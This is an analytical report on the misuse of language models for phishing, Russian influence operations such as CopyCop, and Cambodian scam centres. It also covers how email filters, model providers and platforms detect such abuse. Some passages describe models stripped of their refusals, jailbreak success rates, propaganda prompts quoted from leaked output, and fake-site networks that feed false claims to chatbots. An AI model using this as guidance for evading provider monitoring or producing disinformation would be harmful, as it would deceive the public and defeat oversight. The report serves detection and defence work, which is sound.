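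The researchers had 7,741 staff email addresses, and a web search found public information about 4,010 of their owners. For each of these people, small open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters condensed the search results into a profile, picked a plausible sender from a prepared list, and wrote an email with a link. Typical subjects were conference invitations and offers to collaborate. Generating the 4,010 emails took about 50 hours on one graphics card and cost about $120, or $0.03 per email. A senior researcher who did the same job by hand for 100 people spent seven minutes on each.

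The other staff received one of two generic emails, either a password-change request adapted from the university's earlier training exercises or a staff survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by local models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
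| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The 10.0 per cent is a share of the 3,310 emails sent, while the other three figures are shares of the emails delivered. On that basis, it would be 10.4 per cent.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring emails with a model almost triples the click rate. That comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because most of the generic emails went to people about whom the search had found nothing, and those people clicked less. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen staff who did have public information, and got 32 clicks from 547 delivered emails, or just under 6 per cent. Compared with that group, the click rate for tailored emails was about 1.8 times as high, although this estimate is rough because it relies on only 32 clicks.

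Giving the models more information about a person did not make their emails more effective. Staff with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3 per cent of the tailored emails, about half the rate of other staff and hardly more often than similar staff clicked on generic emails. The researchers found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles vaguely, whereas with short profiles they had only a few facts to repeat.

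The university trains its staff regularly and had warned them a week before that an exercise was coming, which probably kept the click rates down. The weakness of the models probably did too. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models, so an attacker who used a local model for secrecy at that time gave up some quality. That loss shrinks as small models improve.

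If this campaign had run on a hosted model, the model's provider would have had a good chance of noticing it, because one account would have asked for thousands of appealing emails to named employees of the same university, each with a space for a link. Any one of those requests might have come from a conference organiser. The university's filter would have received only the finished emails.

### One email in 3,949

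The click rates do not measure the filter, because the university had whitelisted the sending server so that the filter would let every email through to any address that still worked. The paper's discussion of detection separately reports that the university's commercial spam filter and threat management system flagged 1 of 3,949 emails (0.03 per cent) when "exposed to our attacks".

Czybik and colleagues do not explain how they ran the test behind this result, which would be very bad news for email filtering if taken at face value. The number 3,949 matches none of the groups in their tables, so it is unclear which emails it covers. They also do not mention taking the server off the whitelist first, though their wording implies that they did.

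The set-up also favoured the sender. Each link led to a page that told the visitor about the exercise and explained how to recognise phishing, so a filter that followed the link would have been correct to classify the page as harmless. A real attacker has to host a false login form or a malicious file somewhere, which a filter could detect. The sending domains belonged to the exercise, and the paper does not give their age. They may have had no record of abuse for a reputation system to use, although filters can also treat a domain as suspicious just because it is very new.

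User reports could not have helped much in the exercise because the university told its staff to delete suspicious emails. In a real campaign, some recipients would report them, and the filter could use the first reports to block later copies or remove those already delivered.

So the test mostly shows how a filter performs when it has only the text to go on. That result is striking, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a phishing email reads like any other email. The email scanners they recommend need more than the text, but an email with a clean link from an unknown domain gives them almost nothing else.

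Czybik and colleagues note that their system reused the same sender names, which could have given filters a reliable signal. The 3,310 tailored emails came from a list of 12 senders, an average of about 276 each. Blocking a sender's name after the first few complaints could have stopped most of the remaining emails. The researchers expect attackers to adapt and regard filtering as one layer among several. They most emphasize measures that limit the damage after a click, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login so that a stolen password isn't enough.

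### Language models as filters

The university's filter may have failed on the text because it checked for the wrong things. A language model can assess the request in an email and whether it makes sense coming from that sender. Heiding and colleagues tested this ability in the same study that measured how well models carry out phishing attacks.

In the attacking half of the study, they sent emails to 101 volunteers, mostly from universities. Emails written automatically with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and emails written by human experts each drew clicks from 54 per cent of recipients, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. The 54 per cent rate is far above the 10 per cent in Braunschweig. But the volunteers had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails and supplied their field of work, and the model was much stronger than the one used in Braunschweig, so neither rate can easily be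 applied to the general public.

To test detection, the researchers gave models the sender's address, subject and body of 381 emails and asked how suspicious each one was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97.25 per cent) and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. It caught every AI-written email, including those Claude had written. The ten it missed were all among the 53 ordinary phishing emails from public databases. The researchers had expected those to be easy to detect and could not explain the result.

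The 97 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of a working filter's catch rate. The same tool had produced 301 of the 363 phishing emails from the same prompt template, so the test emails varied much less than those in an inbox. Claude also often cited the sender's address as its reason for suspicion, so the figure does not measure how well it detects phishing from text alone. Results also depended heavily on the model. On the same emails, GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of the phishing and wrongly flagged two of the 18 legitimate messages. It caught 15 per cent of the AI-written emails that had gone to the volunteers.

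The evidence is weakest on false positives. A filter that wrongly flagged 15 per cent of legitimate emails would still have about a one in twenty chance of classifying all 18 legitimate emails correctly. Microsoft (2025) reports that it screens an average of 5 billion emails a day. If nearly all of those were legitimate, a false positive rate of 1 per cent would mean close to 50 million wrongly flagged emails a day.

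Toth and colleagues tested newer models on many more emails. They took 3,300 real messages, divided into phishing, spam and legitimate mail, and had a language model write six variants of each, bringing the total to 23,100. They then used two models to sort the emails, the hosted Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older, open-weight Qwen-2.5-72B. Each model sorted them twice, first with only the subject and body, and then with the sender, links and attachment names as well.

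| | Phishing passed as legitimate | Legitimate mail flagged as phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, text only | 33 | 398 |
| Gemini, with sender, links and attachments | 13 | 215 |
| Qwen, text only | 1,190 | 29 |

With the extra information, Qwen classified 882 phishing emails as legitimate, down from 1,190. Both models missed fewer phishing emails when given signals that rewriting doesn't change, and Gemini also flagged fewer legitimate emails as phishing. The benefit might be smaller in a real inbox, because a model invented many of the links and senders and was instructed to give phishing emails deceptive domains.

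Qwen's accuracy fell on the reworded variants, while Gemini's stayed the same or rose by up to two percentage points. This suggests that rewriting defeats filters that depend on familiar phrases but has much less effect on a model that can identify what an email is asking for. The advantage spammers gain from cheap rewriting may be temporary if providers can afford to run good models on their mail.

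Neither model was useful against ordinary spam. Gemini recognised 29 per cent of it and Qwen 25 per cent, and both classed most of the rest as legitimate. Both did worse with the extra information. An advertisement for shoes is spam only if the recipient didn't ask for it, and the text doesn't show whether she did. Complaints and sending records are better evidence of that than the message itself. For phishing, Gemini's remaining problem was that it wrongly flagged a few per cent of legitimate mail. That error rate would be acceptable for choosing which messages to examine further, but not for deleting them.

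Cost also limits the use of language models to filter email. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails with a language model costs $3 to $9, and that most models would prevent more loss than they cost to run. At that price, screening all of Microsoft's 5 billion daily emails would cost $15 million to $45 million a day. A large provider would have to use a cheaper model of its own or send only doubtful messages to an expensive one.

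### What the large providers report

Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* describes a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam, which by itself blocks 20 per cent more spam than before and reviews a thousand times as many user reports each day. In the first month of the 2024 holiday season, Gmail users reported 35 per cent fewer scams in their inboxes than a year earlier.

That last figure is some of the best available evidence of what gets past a filter, because it counts messages that arrived. The AI-written share of spam in Barracuda's data was rising over the same year, so Gmail seems to have more than kept up. But users report only the scams they recognise, so if models make scams more convincing, reports could fall while losses rise.

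Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. At exactly 99.9 per cent, about 10,000 a minute would get through, or 14 million a day. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* reported the same percentage years ago. Google's figure combines crude bulk spam with careful phishing, which is a tiny part of the total, so it could stay at 99.9 per cent even if the filters caught much less of that phishing.

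Microsoft (2026) publishes a quarterly comparison of its own email filter, Defender, with those of its competitors. Between February and April 2026, Defender missed 59 per cent fewer serious threats than the next best filter that works before delivery. Microsoft doesn't say what share of all threats either filter missed. The comparison also leaves out phishing emails that get past every filter and fool every recipient, because it counts a message only if somebody eventually recognises it as a threat.

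According to the same report, customers who ran another company's product on top of Defender caught on average only 0.13 per cent more malicious mail in the latest quarter than Defender would have caught alone. Either Defender leaves very little to catch, or the products make the same mistakes. This figure doesn't measure the effect of losing a provider's check on its model, because that check uses information no email filter has.

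Microsoft puts Defender's contribution after delivery at 96 per cent, up from about 71 per cent a quarter earlier. This appears to be Defender's share of the removals made by Defender and the add-on products, so it does not measure how many malicious messages nobody removed.

A provider the size of Microsoft has a large advantage over a single university because it can see a campaign across all its customers. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes an automated business email compromise campaign that reached more than 67,000 users at over 42,000 organisations in less than three hours. That averages fewer than two recipients per organisation, so a company looking only at its own mail would typically have seen one or two polite requests. KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* quotes Microsoft's finding that the sender used shared infrastructure for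 two successive lures, one of which asked for an executive's salary to go to a new account. A provider that can see all 67,000 messages can use that infrastructure as a signal even if the sender rewords every email. But three hours is little time to act on it, and these messages did reach their recipients.

Attackers can also switch from email to other channels. KnowBe4 reports that Microsoft's researchers warned of a surge in phishing through Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat service where email filters do not apply. Microsoft could still check these messages because they pass through its service, but it would have to build up sender reputations and complaint records again for Teams.

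### What a filter does to a phisher's income

A filter can make a campaign fail without catching every email, because it also reduces the expected income from each one. Heiding and colleagues calculate this income by multiplying the chance of a click, the chance that a click leads to money, and the amount. They use $136 for the amount. Nobody has a credible figure for how often clicks lead to money in fraud, so they use 2.35 per cent, the median rate at which visitors to ordinary commercial websites become customers.

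At their click rate of 54 per cent, each AI-written email would earn about $1.72. Sending it costs about 9 cents, made up of 5 cents for the model and the domain and a minute's work at the world's average wage. A filter would have to stop about 95 per cent of the emails before the sender lost money. At the click rate of 10 per cent in Braunschweig, the income falls to 32 cents and the filter has to stop only about 73 per cent. If only 0.6 per cent of clicks pay, as in the least successful industry they considered, the campaign loses money even without a filter.

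These estimates are rough and leave out the cost of building the tool and the labour of turning a click into cash. Even so, the price of fresh domains matters, because a filter that forces phishers to change domains ten times as often would raise the domain cost from one cent to ten, more than all the other costs counted here combined.

The calculations apply only to people who send phishing emails for profit. Heiding and colleagues exclude attackers with other aims, citing the 2016 email that deceived John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. An attacker who wants one particular person's correspondence can justify buying a new domain and spending an hour on a single message, and will never send enough messages for a filter to recognise a pattern.

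## CopyCop, a Russian influence operation that runs its own language models

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public opinion through fake or disguised sources. It usually has no income that filtering could reduce. Often a government funds it, and may keep doing so for years without knowing how many people it has persuaded.

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, appears to run language models on its own servers, where no provider could read its prompts or ban its accounts. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a study by the security company Recorded Future's Insikt Group, reports at least 200 new websites in addition to 94 that had targeted Germany's election in February, and puts the total for 2025, up to September, at over 300. Most pose as fictional local news outlets. At least 141 were French and 35 American, and one group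 posed as a fact-checking organisation that published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

The study concludes that John Mark Dougan, a former American sheriff's deputy who lives in Moscow, very likely runs the sites. He has support from a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Recorded Future treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as the same operation, while VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, treats CopyCop as a set of websites used by several Russian operations, including Storm-1516.

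For months, a typical site posts real news rewritten by a language model, including entertainment and technology stories, so that it looks like a working newspaper. Then it publishes a fake story, such as the claim in May 2025 that Armenia's prime minister had bought a villa in Marseille with French aid money, and friendly influencers share the link. The think tank or Dougan probably prepares these fakes individually. The model mostly supplies the hundreds of ordinary articles around them, which would otherwise take a newsroom to write.

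### Evidence that the network runs its own model

Dougan has been fairly open about his methods. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there was no very good model for amplifying Russian news, and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's open-weight Llama. He had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on. Footage from an interview with French journalists shows a script that calls Ollama, a program for running models locally.

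An article on one fake American site included model output giving a knowledge cutoff of January 2023. The smallest Llama 3 model has a cutoff of March 2023, and the date models give is often slightly wrong. Recorded Future therefore suspects two versions of that model that other people had modified to remove its refusals. It chose those two chiefly because they were the most popular of their kind, so the identification is a guess, though a reasonable one.

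Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, tried to test it. They collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites and compared them with 2,385 articles by human journalists. Their method relies on the observation that a model asked to rewrite a text changes less if a model wrote the original. They scored each rewrite as

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer text),

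so a 1,000-character article that needed 300 edits would score 0.7. If Llama 3 had written the propaganda, it should leave the propaganda more intact than the journalism.

All three suspected Llama models behaved this way. So did Mistral, which showed the widest gap, and a model built on it, though nobody had suspected either. Google's Gemma showed the opposite pattern, and Qwen showed no significant difference. Icard and colleagues read this as support for Llama 3 and a hint that the operators also used Mistral. But the strongest result was for a model outside the original theory, and the two sets of articles differ in much more than who wrote them. The support is therefore weak, and Dougan's own words and script are better evidence.

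The Washington Post and the US Treasury say that the GRU helped to pay for the servers. In November 2026 hackers published data from Dougan's devices, and the German newsroom CORRECTIV checked samples of it. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that the data confirm that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise financed Dougan, and show that an associate, Yuri Khoroshevsky, regularly sent him proof of payment for running his fake sites in 2022 and 2023. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) identifies Khoroshevsky as an officer of GRU Unit 29155 who worked under cover at the think tank. These payments cannot have been for servers running Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, but they do support the account of who was paying.

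The leak also contained a simulation of a program Dougan had built to spread disinformation articles in bulk with the help of AI. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) calls the program the heart of the campaign.

One CopyCop article, about the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, opened with the model's checklist of its ten instructions and a note on how it had met each one. The operators had told it to rewrite the source in French, remove any mention of other media, condemn President Macron and the Ukrainian leadership, and "Talk About Putin Positively". A model provider would easily have noticed an account that sent those instructions with thousands of news stories.

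Refusals alone might not have stopped the network. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* reports how often testers got models to produce misinformation, partly by using jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 5.75 per cent of prompts and GPT-5 for 17 per cent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 71.25 per cent, close to the 74.25 per cent for the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. Dougan could probably have found a hosted model that would write his articles, but using his own servers meant that no provider could read his account history and close the account.

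### How researchers found the sites

Researchers found the sites mainly through how the operators had set them up. The 35 American domains were all registered on 29 January 2025. Most were behind Cloudflare, a service that hides a website's real server, but Recorded Future traced them to a single address. Another domain at that address led to the fake fact-checking group, and one of that group's sites was on a Russian server that also hosted Dougan's personal projects.

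The researchers listed at least 43 throwaway email addresses that the operators had used to register domains for the French sites in clusters. They could use an address or an email account from one confirmed site to find others, including older ones that nobody had reported. This led them to the website of an invented French royalist party, which was registered in August 2024 and whose purpose remains unclear.

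Researchers also found leads in the accounts that shared the links. Recorded Future saw two influencers post identical text within 20 minutes of each other. *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab and the Armenian outlet CivilNet, covered 45 campaigns that researchers attribute to Storm-1516. One of the best-connected accounts it found had promoted the villa story in 2025.

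By then the operators had become more careful in some ways. The investigators examined twelve English- and French-language sites, most of them aimed at Armenia, and found no two that shared a server address or visitor-tracking code. They still connected ten of the sites, largely through a commercial template used with nearly the same settings. On a 0-to-100 scale of similarity in page structure, unrelated sites usually score below 50, and the closest pairs here scored between 81 and 88.

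Eighteen Armenian-language sites looked more varied, with sixteen templates between them, but all eighteen gave their image files short random names drawn from the same unusual set of letters and digits. DFRLab found this pattern in none of the 43 other Armenian outlets it checked, which suggests that a single custom tool published to all eighteen sites. On 13 May the same picture appeared on fifteen of the sites within 45 minutes, and from that date none of them used the old naming pattern. Investigators lost an almost conclusive signal in a day, although the simultaneous change was also a sign of central control.

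None of these signals depends on how well the articles are written, so a better language model would not remove them, but publishing through real news outlets would. More than half of the stories about Armenia first appeared in established Turkish outlets, which have real audiences and political leanings from left-wing to Islamist. Accounts linked to Storm-1516 then cited the stories as "Turkish media reports". The investigators examined these outlets in the same way and found no meaningful technical connection among them. They did not establish that the outlets were taking part in the operation.

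### Would a better model make fewer slips?

The articles also contained remarks from the model to its operator. A supposed exclusive about Russian retaliation against Ukraine ended with the words "Please note that this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". Recorded Future thinks that uncensored local models probably made such slips more likely, because the methods for removing refusals can also make a model worse at following instructions. Other fragments suggested that the operators were struggling to get their model to return articles in the structured format their software required.

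Icard and colleagues used a language model to search all 2,646 articles for such traces. It found 115 with comments on the task, 81 with a statement of the model's role, such as "expert with over 30 years of experience", and 42 with stray English. Together these make up 9 per cent of the articles, spread over 50 of the 84 sites. Nobody compared these results with human judgments, so the figure is approximate. About nine articles in ten had no detected trace, so a reader who saw only one of those would not have had this clue.

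The explanation from uncensored models is plausible for a small model of 2024 but incomplete, because someone also had to publish the Epstein article without reading its first line. Careless publication happens with hosted models too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operator who used ChatGPT to write about African politics and tried to disguise the result. In one article on a Ghanaian news site, somebody had deleted the long dashes that readers associate with AI text, which left the sentences garbled.

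The open-weight models of 2026 should make the slips much easier to avoid. Icard and colleagues found them with Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model that can return its answers in a strict format. Dougan's team could download it and run the same search before publication. King's College London's *AI propaganda factories* argues that even small local models can now keep up a consistent persona and hold conversations without human input.

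Operators do not always use what is available, though. In 2026 DFRLab was still finding Russian words in the middle of fluent Armenian sentences, including a Russian word for "headquarters" with an Armenian ending. One article also contained scraps of English and Chinese. Such slips will probably keep exposing careless operators, but they are a poor basis for a defence because careful operators can easily remove them.

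Identifying machine-written text by its style is no substitute. The rewriting test took an average of 95.5 hours of graphics-card time per candidate model, or more than a minute per article, which is too much computation for a platform to run on every post. Even correctly identifying a post as machine-written would not show that it was deceptive, because much honest material online is also machine-written.

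### What exposure achieved

Finding CopyCop's sites has not been enough to stop it. Recorded Future had been publishing reports on the network since May 2024, and others, including Clemson University, Microsoft and the European Union's diplomatic service, had broadly confirmed its findings. Yet in September 2025 Recorded Future judged the network's impact to be significant compared with other Russian operations, with high rates of engagement from real users.

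It rated that impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for an operation that stays within one community on one platform, to 6. CopyCop's stories routinely reached categories 3 and 4, meaning they spread on several platforms or got into the mainstream media. Some had earlier reached category 5, where celebrities or other prominent people repeat the claim. The scale does not measure how many people believe a story.

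Governments also acted on the findings. The US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise for its part in deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 election. In a report on Storm-1516, the SGDSN, the French defence and security secretariat that includes VIGINUM, discusses possible coordination by a Russian intelligence service. Germany summoned the Russian ambassador in December 2025. The EU sanctioned Dougan the same month for receiving Russian support and instructions for influencing elections, according to the summary in Faktenfackel's *CORRECTIV* (2026).

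The operation continued in 2026, when, according to Hock, it tried to stir up voters before state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reported faked claims about three candidates the day before the US midterms.

The campaign against Armenia was larger. DFRLab counted over 149.5 million views on X for 475 posts from 15 of the 45 campaigns. The view count should be treated with caution because the posts drew only 175,781 likes, replies and other interactions, or about one for every 850 views. English posts made up 91 per cent of the total, so most of the intended audience was probably outside Armenia. The most active account across all 45 campaigns averaged over 325 posts a day, nearly all of them reposts, which suggests some automation.

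Some of the engagement may also have been paid for. VIGINUM has reported that Storm-1516's operators paid social media accounts directly to spread their stories. Researchers at Clemson University found a group of commercial marketing accounts, many with links to Nigeria or elsewhere in Africa, that had switched to political messages before Hungary's 2026 election. At least seven of those accounts reappeared in the Armenian campaigns. The views are much stronger evidence that X distributed the stories widely than that the public took them up.

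Exposure did some damage. All 84 sites that Icard and colleagues studied have shut down, and domains were already going offline while they were collecting the articles. From March 2025 the operators placed copies of some French sites under the addresses of others, so that the material would survive the loss of one domain. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a hosting provider also blocked at least three imitation Wikipedias that another Russian organisation had created.

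Social media platforms often take content down late. According to UNITED24 Media's *Fake News Flooding Europe*, one Storm-1516 video from the 2024 US campaign had 4.3 million views before it was removed.

Yet the companies that host the sites or carry links to them had time to act earlier. Of the 35 American sites that Recorded Future found in April 2025, only six had published one of the network's own fakes or appeared on social media by September. The other 29 were still running rewritten news, and blocking them would have disabled them before they were used for a single fake. The obstacle was getting somebody to act, because a hosting company has little reason to investigate a customer who republishes dull news, and a platform earns money from posts that hold people's attention.

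Chatbots also repeat the stories. Dougan has said he wants to influence the output of language models, and a model may treat hundreds of sites repeating one claim as independent confirmation. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that mainstream media had barely covered. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven out of ten answers. The rate would probably be much lower for well-reported news. The chatbot's provider is a downstream intermediary here. It cannot see how Dougan's model wrote an article, but it can stop its own model from relying on sites that researchers have already identified.

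### What OpenAI could see in its own logs

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes four influence operations whose members used ChatGPT. In each case, OpenAI had material that no social platform could have obtained from the posts.

| Operation | In the ChatGPT logs | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | A request to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and status reports to edit | Activity that matched some of the tactics in the reports |
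| "No Bell", pro-Russian articles about Africa | Instructions and feedback in Russian from the user's manager | Facebook Pages posing as African news outlets, and articles by a "Dr Manuel Godsin" who seems not to exist |
| "Trolling Stone", in defence of an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | A quota of 20 posts a day for each fake account, and a demand for daily progress updates | Facebook Pages posing as Argentine news outlets, with managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan |
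| "Fish Food", linked to the Russian network Rybar | Batches of comments, and plans for covert campaigns in Africa | Posts by Rybar and by accounts with no declared connection to it |

In the most revealing case, OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against the prime minister, but the user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. Its tactics included filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, forging documents and impersonating US officials to frighten critics.

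A platform that received one of those false complaints would have struggled to connect it to a forged letter somewhere else. OpenAI learned of the connection from a participant's progress report. But according to the same reports, the operation used models on its own machines, especially Chinese ones, so banning the participant's ChatGPT account would have had little effect on the rest of it. OpenAI discovered the operation because the participant used ChatGPT for office work, and would have found nothing if the participant had edited the reports with a local model too.

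OpenAI also depends on leads from other companies. It began investigating "No Bell" after a lead from Meta, which banned the operation's Facebook Pages. The user seems to have tried several models, asking ChatGPT to write instructions for Google's image generator and to alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made. OpenAI concludes that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. Each provider then sees only part of an operation, and providers can piece together the whole only by exchanging leads. *ChatGPT помог создать фабрику влияния, а потом помог её раскрыть* (Antipov, 2026), published in August 2026, describes another network that exposed itself through ChatGPT. That network had a fake research institute, invented experts and stolen academic papers.

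Most of the operations in the February report got little attention on social media. The "Trolling Stone" Pages usually had a few hundred followers, and their posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. The largest "No Bell" Page had about 3,000 followers. Both operations had more success placing articles on ordinary news sites in Argentina and Africa, so OpenAI put them at the low end of category 4.

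In "Fish Food", some machine-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, a difference OpenAI attributes mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. The small audiences therefore shouldn't be credited to the bans, nor CopyCop's larger one to its freedom from monitoring. Anyone can now produce text easily, but an established audience is still scarce, and the platform that hosts it can take it away. This is a strong argument for detecting public propaganda downstream, whichever model wrote it.

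### Platforms and the researchers who watch them

A platform has much more data on its accounts than outside researchers do. It can see which accounts log in from the same device or use the same phone number, and it can watch accounts act together before any of their posts becomes popular. Outsiders have to infer such links from public traces. DFRLab sampled posts from the Armenian campaigns and could not identify a country for more than half of them.

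It also looked for coordination by comparing the wording of posts. The method lists each post's words and word pairs, gives more weight to those that few other posts use, and scores the overlap between two posts from 0 to 1. The investigators treated pairs scoring above 0.75 as highly similar. They warn that journalists covering the same event will also use the same names and phrases, and that machine translation can make posts look more alike than they were. A platform that banned accounts on this evidence alone would silence some honest people who had only shared a story. Some of CopyCop's amplifiers may also be ordinary users who believe what they post, and banning them would mean judging their opinions.

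Identity checks are not enough to catch these accounts either. Many of the accounts that spread the Armenian stories had passed X's identity check, and X's ranking system favours verified accounts. In the fifteen campaigns for which DFRLab counted views, the share of accounts that were verified varied widely and had no clear relation to the number of views. Verification makes it harder to run thousands of accounts, but it does not stop real people from renting out their accounts.

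Researchers now have less access to platform data than they had a few years ago. X ended free access to its data interface in 2023. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, and replaced it with a library that fewer people can use. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its US fact-checking programme with notes that users write.

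By contrast, European law has since October 2025 allowed researchers vetted by a national regulator to request internal data from the largest platforms if they are studying risks such as election interference. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data and partly because its paid check marks misled users about who was behind an account.

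This access matters more when the model runs locally. For operations that used ChatGPT, OpenAI had its own records to compare with the platforms'. For CopyCop, investigators have the public record, the platforms' data and sometimes material from a hack, but little else. If a platform neither investigates nor lets others investigate, nobody does the work that a model provider could have done.

### Persuasion in private

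All of these methods depend on the propaganda becoming public at some point, but a conversation with a chatbot can stay private. Someone could build a free study or companionship app on a downloaded model and instruct the model to work political arguments into its answers. Each user would have a different, private conversation, so no identical posts would appear on a platform. The company that trained the model would not see the conversations either.

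The operator would first have to attract users and keep them, which may be harder than producing the arguments. An app store could remove the app, but it does not see the conversations. It would probably depend on complaints, and users who never noticed the bias would have no reason to make them.

A social platform cannot see a user's conversation with a chatbot elsewhere, whether the chatbot argues for its side openly or covertly. A propagandist with a local model could offer an openly partisan chatbot to anyone willing to talk. The user would at least know that the chatbot was taking a side, and could complain to the app store or show the conversation to a journalist.

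## Cambodian scam centres found through WhatsApp and ChatGPT

Scammers also talk to their targets in private, often for weeks. But they need accounts and phone numbers to reach people, and they eventually ask for money, so other companies have something to detect. OpenAI has published two cases in which the same people used both ChatGPT and WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, which makes it possible to compare what each company could see.

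### Four kinds of scam around Poipet

The more recent case began with a lead from WhatsApp. According to *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), OpenAI's investigators followed the lead to a coordinated network of ChatGPT accounts, probably in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city known for scam compounds. OpenAI banned the accounts and published the case in July.

The network ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time and often blended them. Some users posed as romantic partners and later brought up cryptocurrency or gold trading. Others claimed to be gambling site staff with a bonus to pay out, or police officers collecting a fine for a serious crime. ChatGPT translated their chats and produced images of forged documents, including passports, legal notices and confirmations of share purchases.

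Some users also managed the business with ChatGPT, keeping records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and translating discussions about expired visas. They made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and work permits. A few conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. This fits a known pattern in which gangs lure people with false job offers and then hold them through debt, although OpenAI could not establish what had happened to any particular worker.

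Judging by the scammers' messages, the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some conversations mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses.

### A WhatsApp group of invented investors

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes the other case. A group that probably worked from Cambodia used ChatGPT to write text messages and sent them in bulk to American phone numbers. One of the texts reached an OpenAI investigator and invited them to a WhatsApp group with a name like that of a real investment firm.

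Anyone who joined a group soon saw half a dozen accounts chatting about investments. One posed as an expert, and the others posed as investors with varying confidence and experience. The scammers had scripted every line and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. Eventually the expert suggested that the newcomer invest too. WhatsApp later banned the groups.

### What each company could see

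OpenAI divides such scams into three stages, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting. The ping is the first contact. In the zing, the scammer stirs up an emotion in the target, such as greed, affection or fear of arrest. In the sting, the scammer extracts money or valuable information. The table combines the two cases.

| Stage | OpenAI | WhatsApp | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Requests to write text messages and translate opening chats | New accounts and groups, and strangers joining them | Phone networks: bulk messages to American numbers |
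| Emotional pressure | The investors' entire conversation; love letters; promises of "risk-free" returns | Which accounts are active and when, but no text unless somebody reports it | Nothing, unless the chat moves to another app |
| Extraction of money | Demands for deposits, activation fees and fines | The same chat | Bank or cryptocurrency exchange: the payment |

Scammers move people between services, which narrows each company's view of the scam. Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) describes an earlier Cambodian case on which Meta and OpenAI both acted. The first text message had a link to a WhatsApp chat. The scammers quickly sent the target on to Telegram, where the job was to like TikTok videos. They reported how much the target had supposedly earned, then asked for a deposit into a cryptocurrency account as the next task. OpenAI (2025) found recruitment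 messages of this kind in six languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole.

WhatsApp may have seen only a few minutes of that scam. OpenAI could see more of it, because a scammer who can't write the victim's language needs a translator at every step. The model's provider can therefore follow a conversation from app to app, even when the companies running those apps can't see each other's messages.

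### Detecting scams without reading messages

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender and recipient can read them. The company therefore has to judge accounts mainly by their behaviour. According to Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud*, WhatsApp uses machine learning to find fake accounts, fraudulent activity and bulk messaging, and lets people block and report scammers.

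Somebody with a new phone usually writes first to friends, who reply. A scam centre might register numbers in batches and write to strangers, most of whom ignore the messages while some block the sender. This difference is visible without reading the messages. WhatsApp also checks information about the device, and Qatar Living's *WhatsApp Confirms Mistaken Account Bans as Users Report Sudden Restrictions* (2026) lists bulk-messaging tools and unofficial versions of the app among WhatsApp's grounds for a ban.

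A scripted group could stand out in a similar way if a new account creates it, strangers join, and the same six accounts do nearly all the talking. If those six also share devices or an internet connection, one operation probably controls them. OpenAI does not explain how WhatsApp identified the investment groups, but signals like these would be the same whichever model translated the script.

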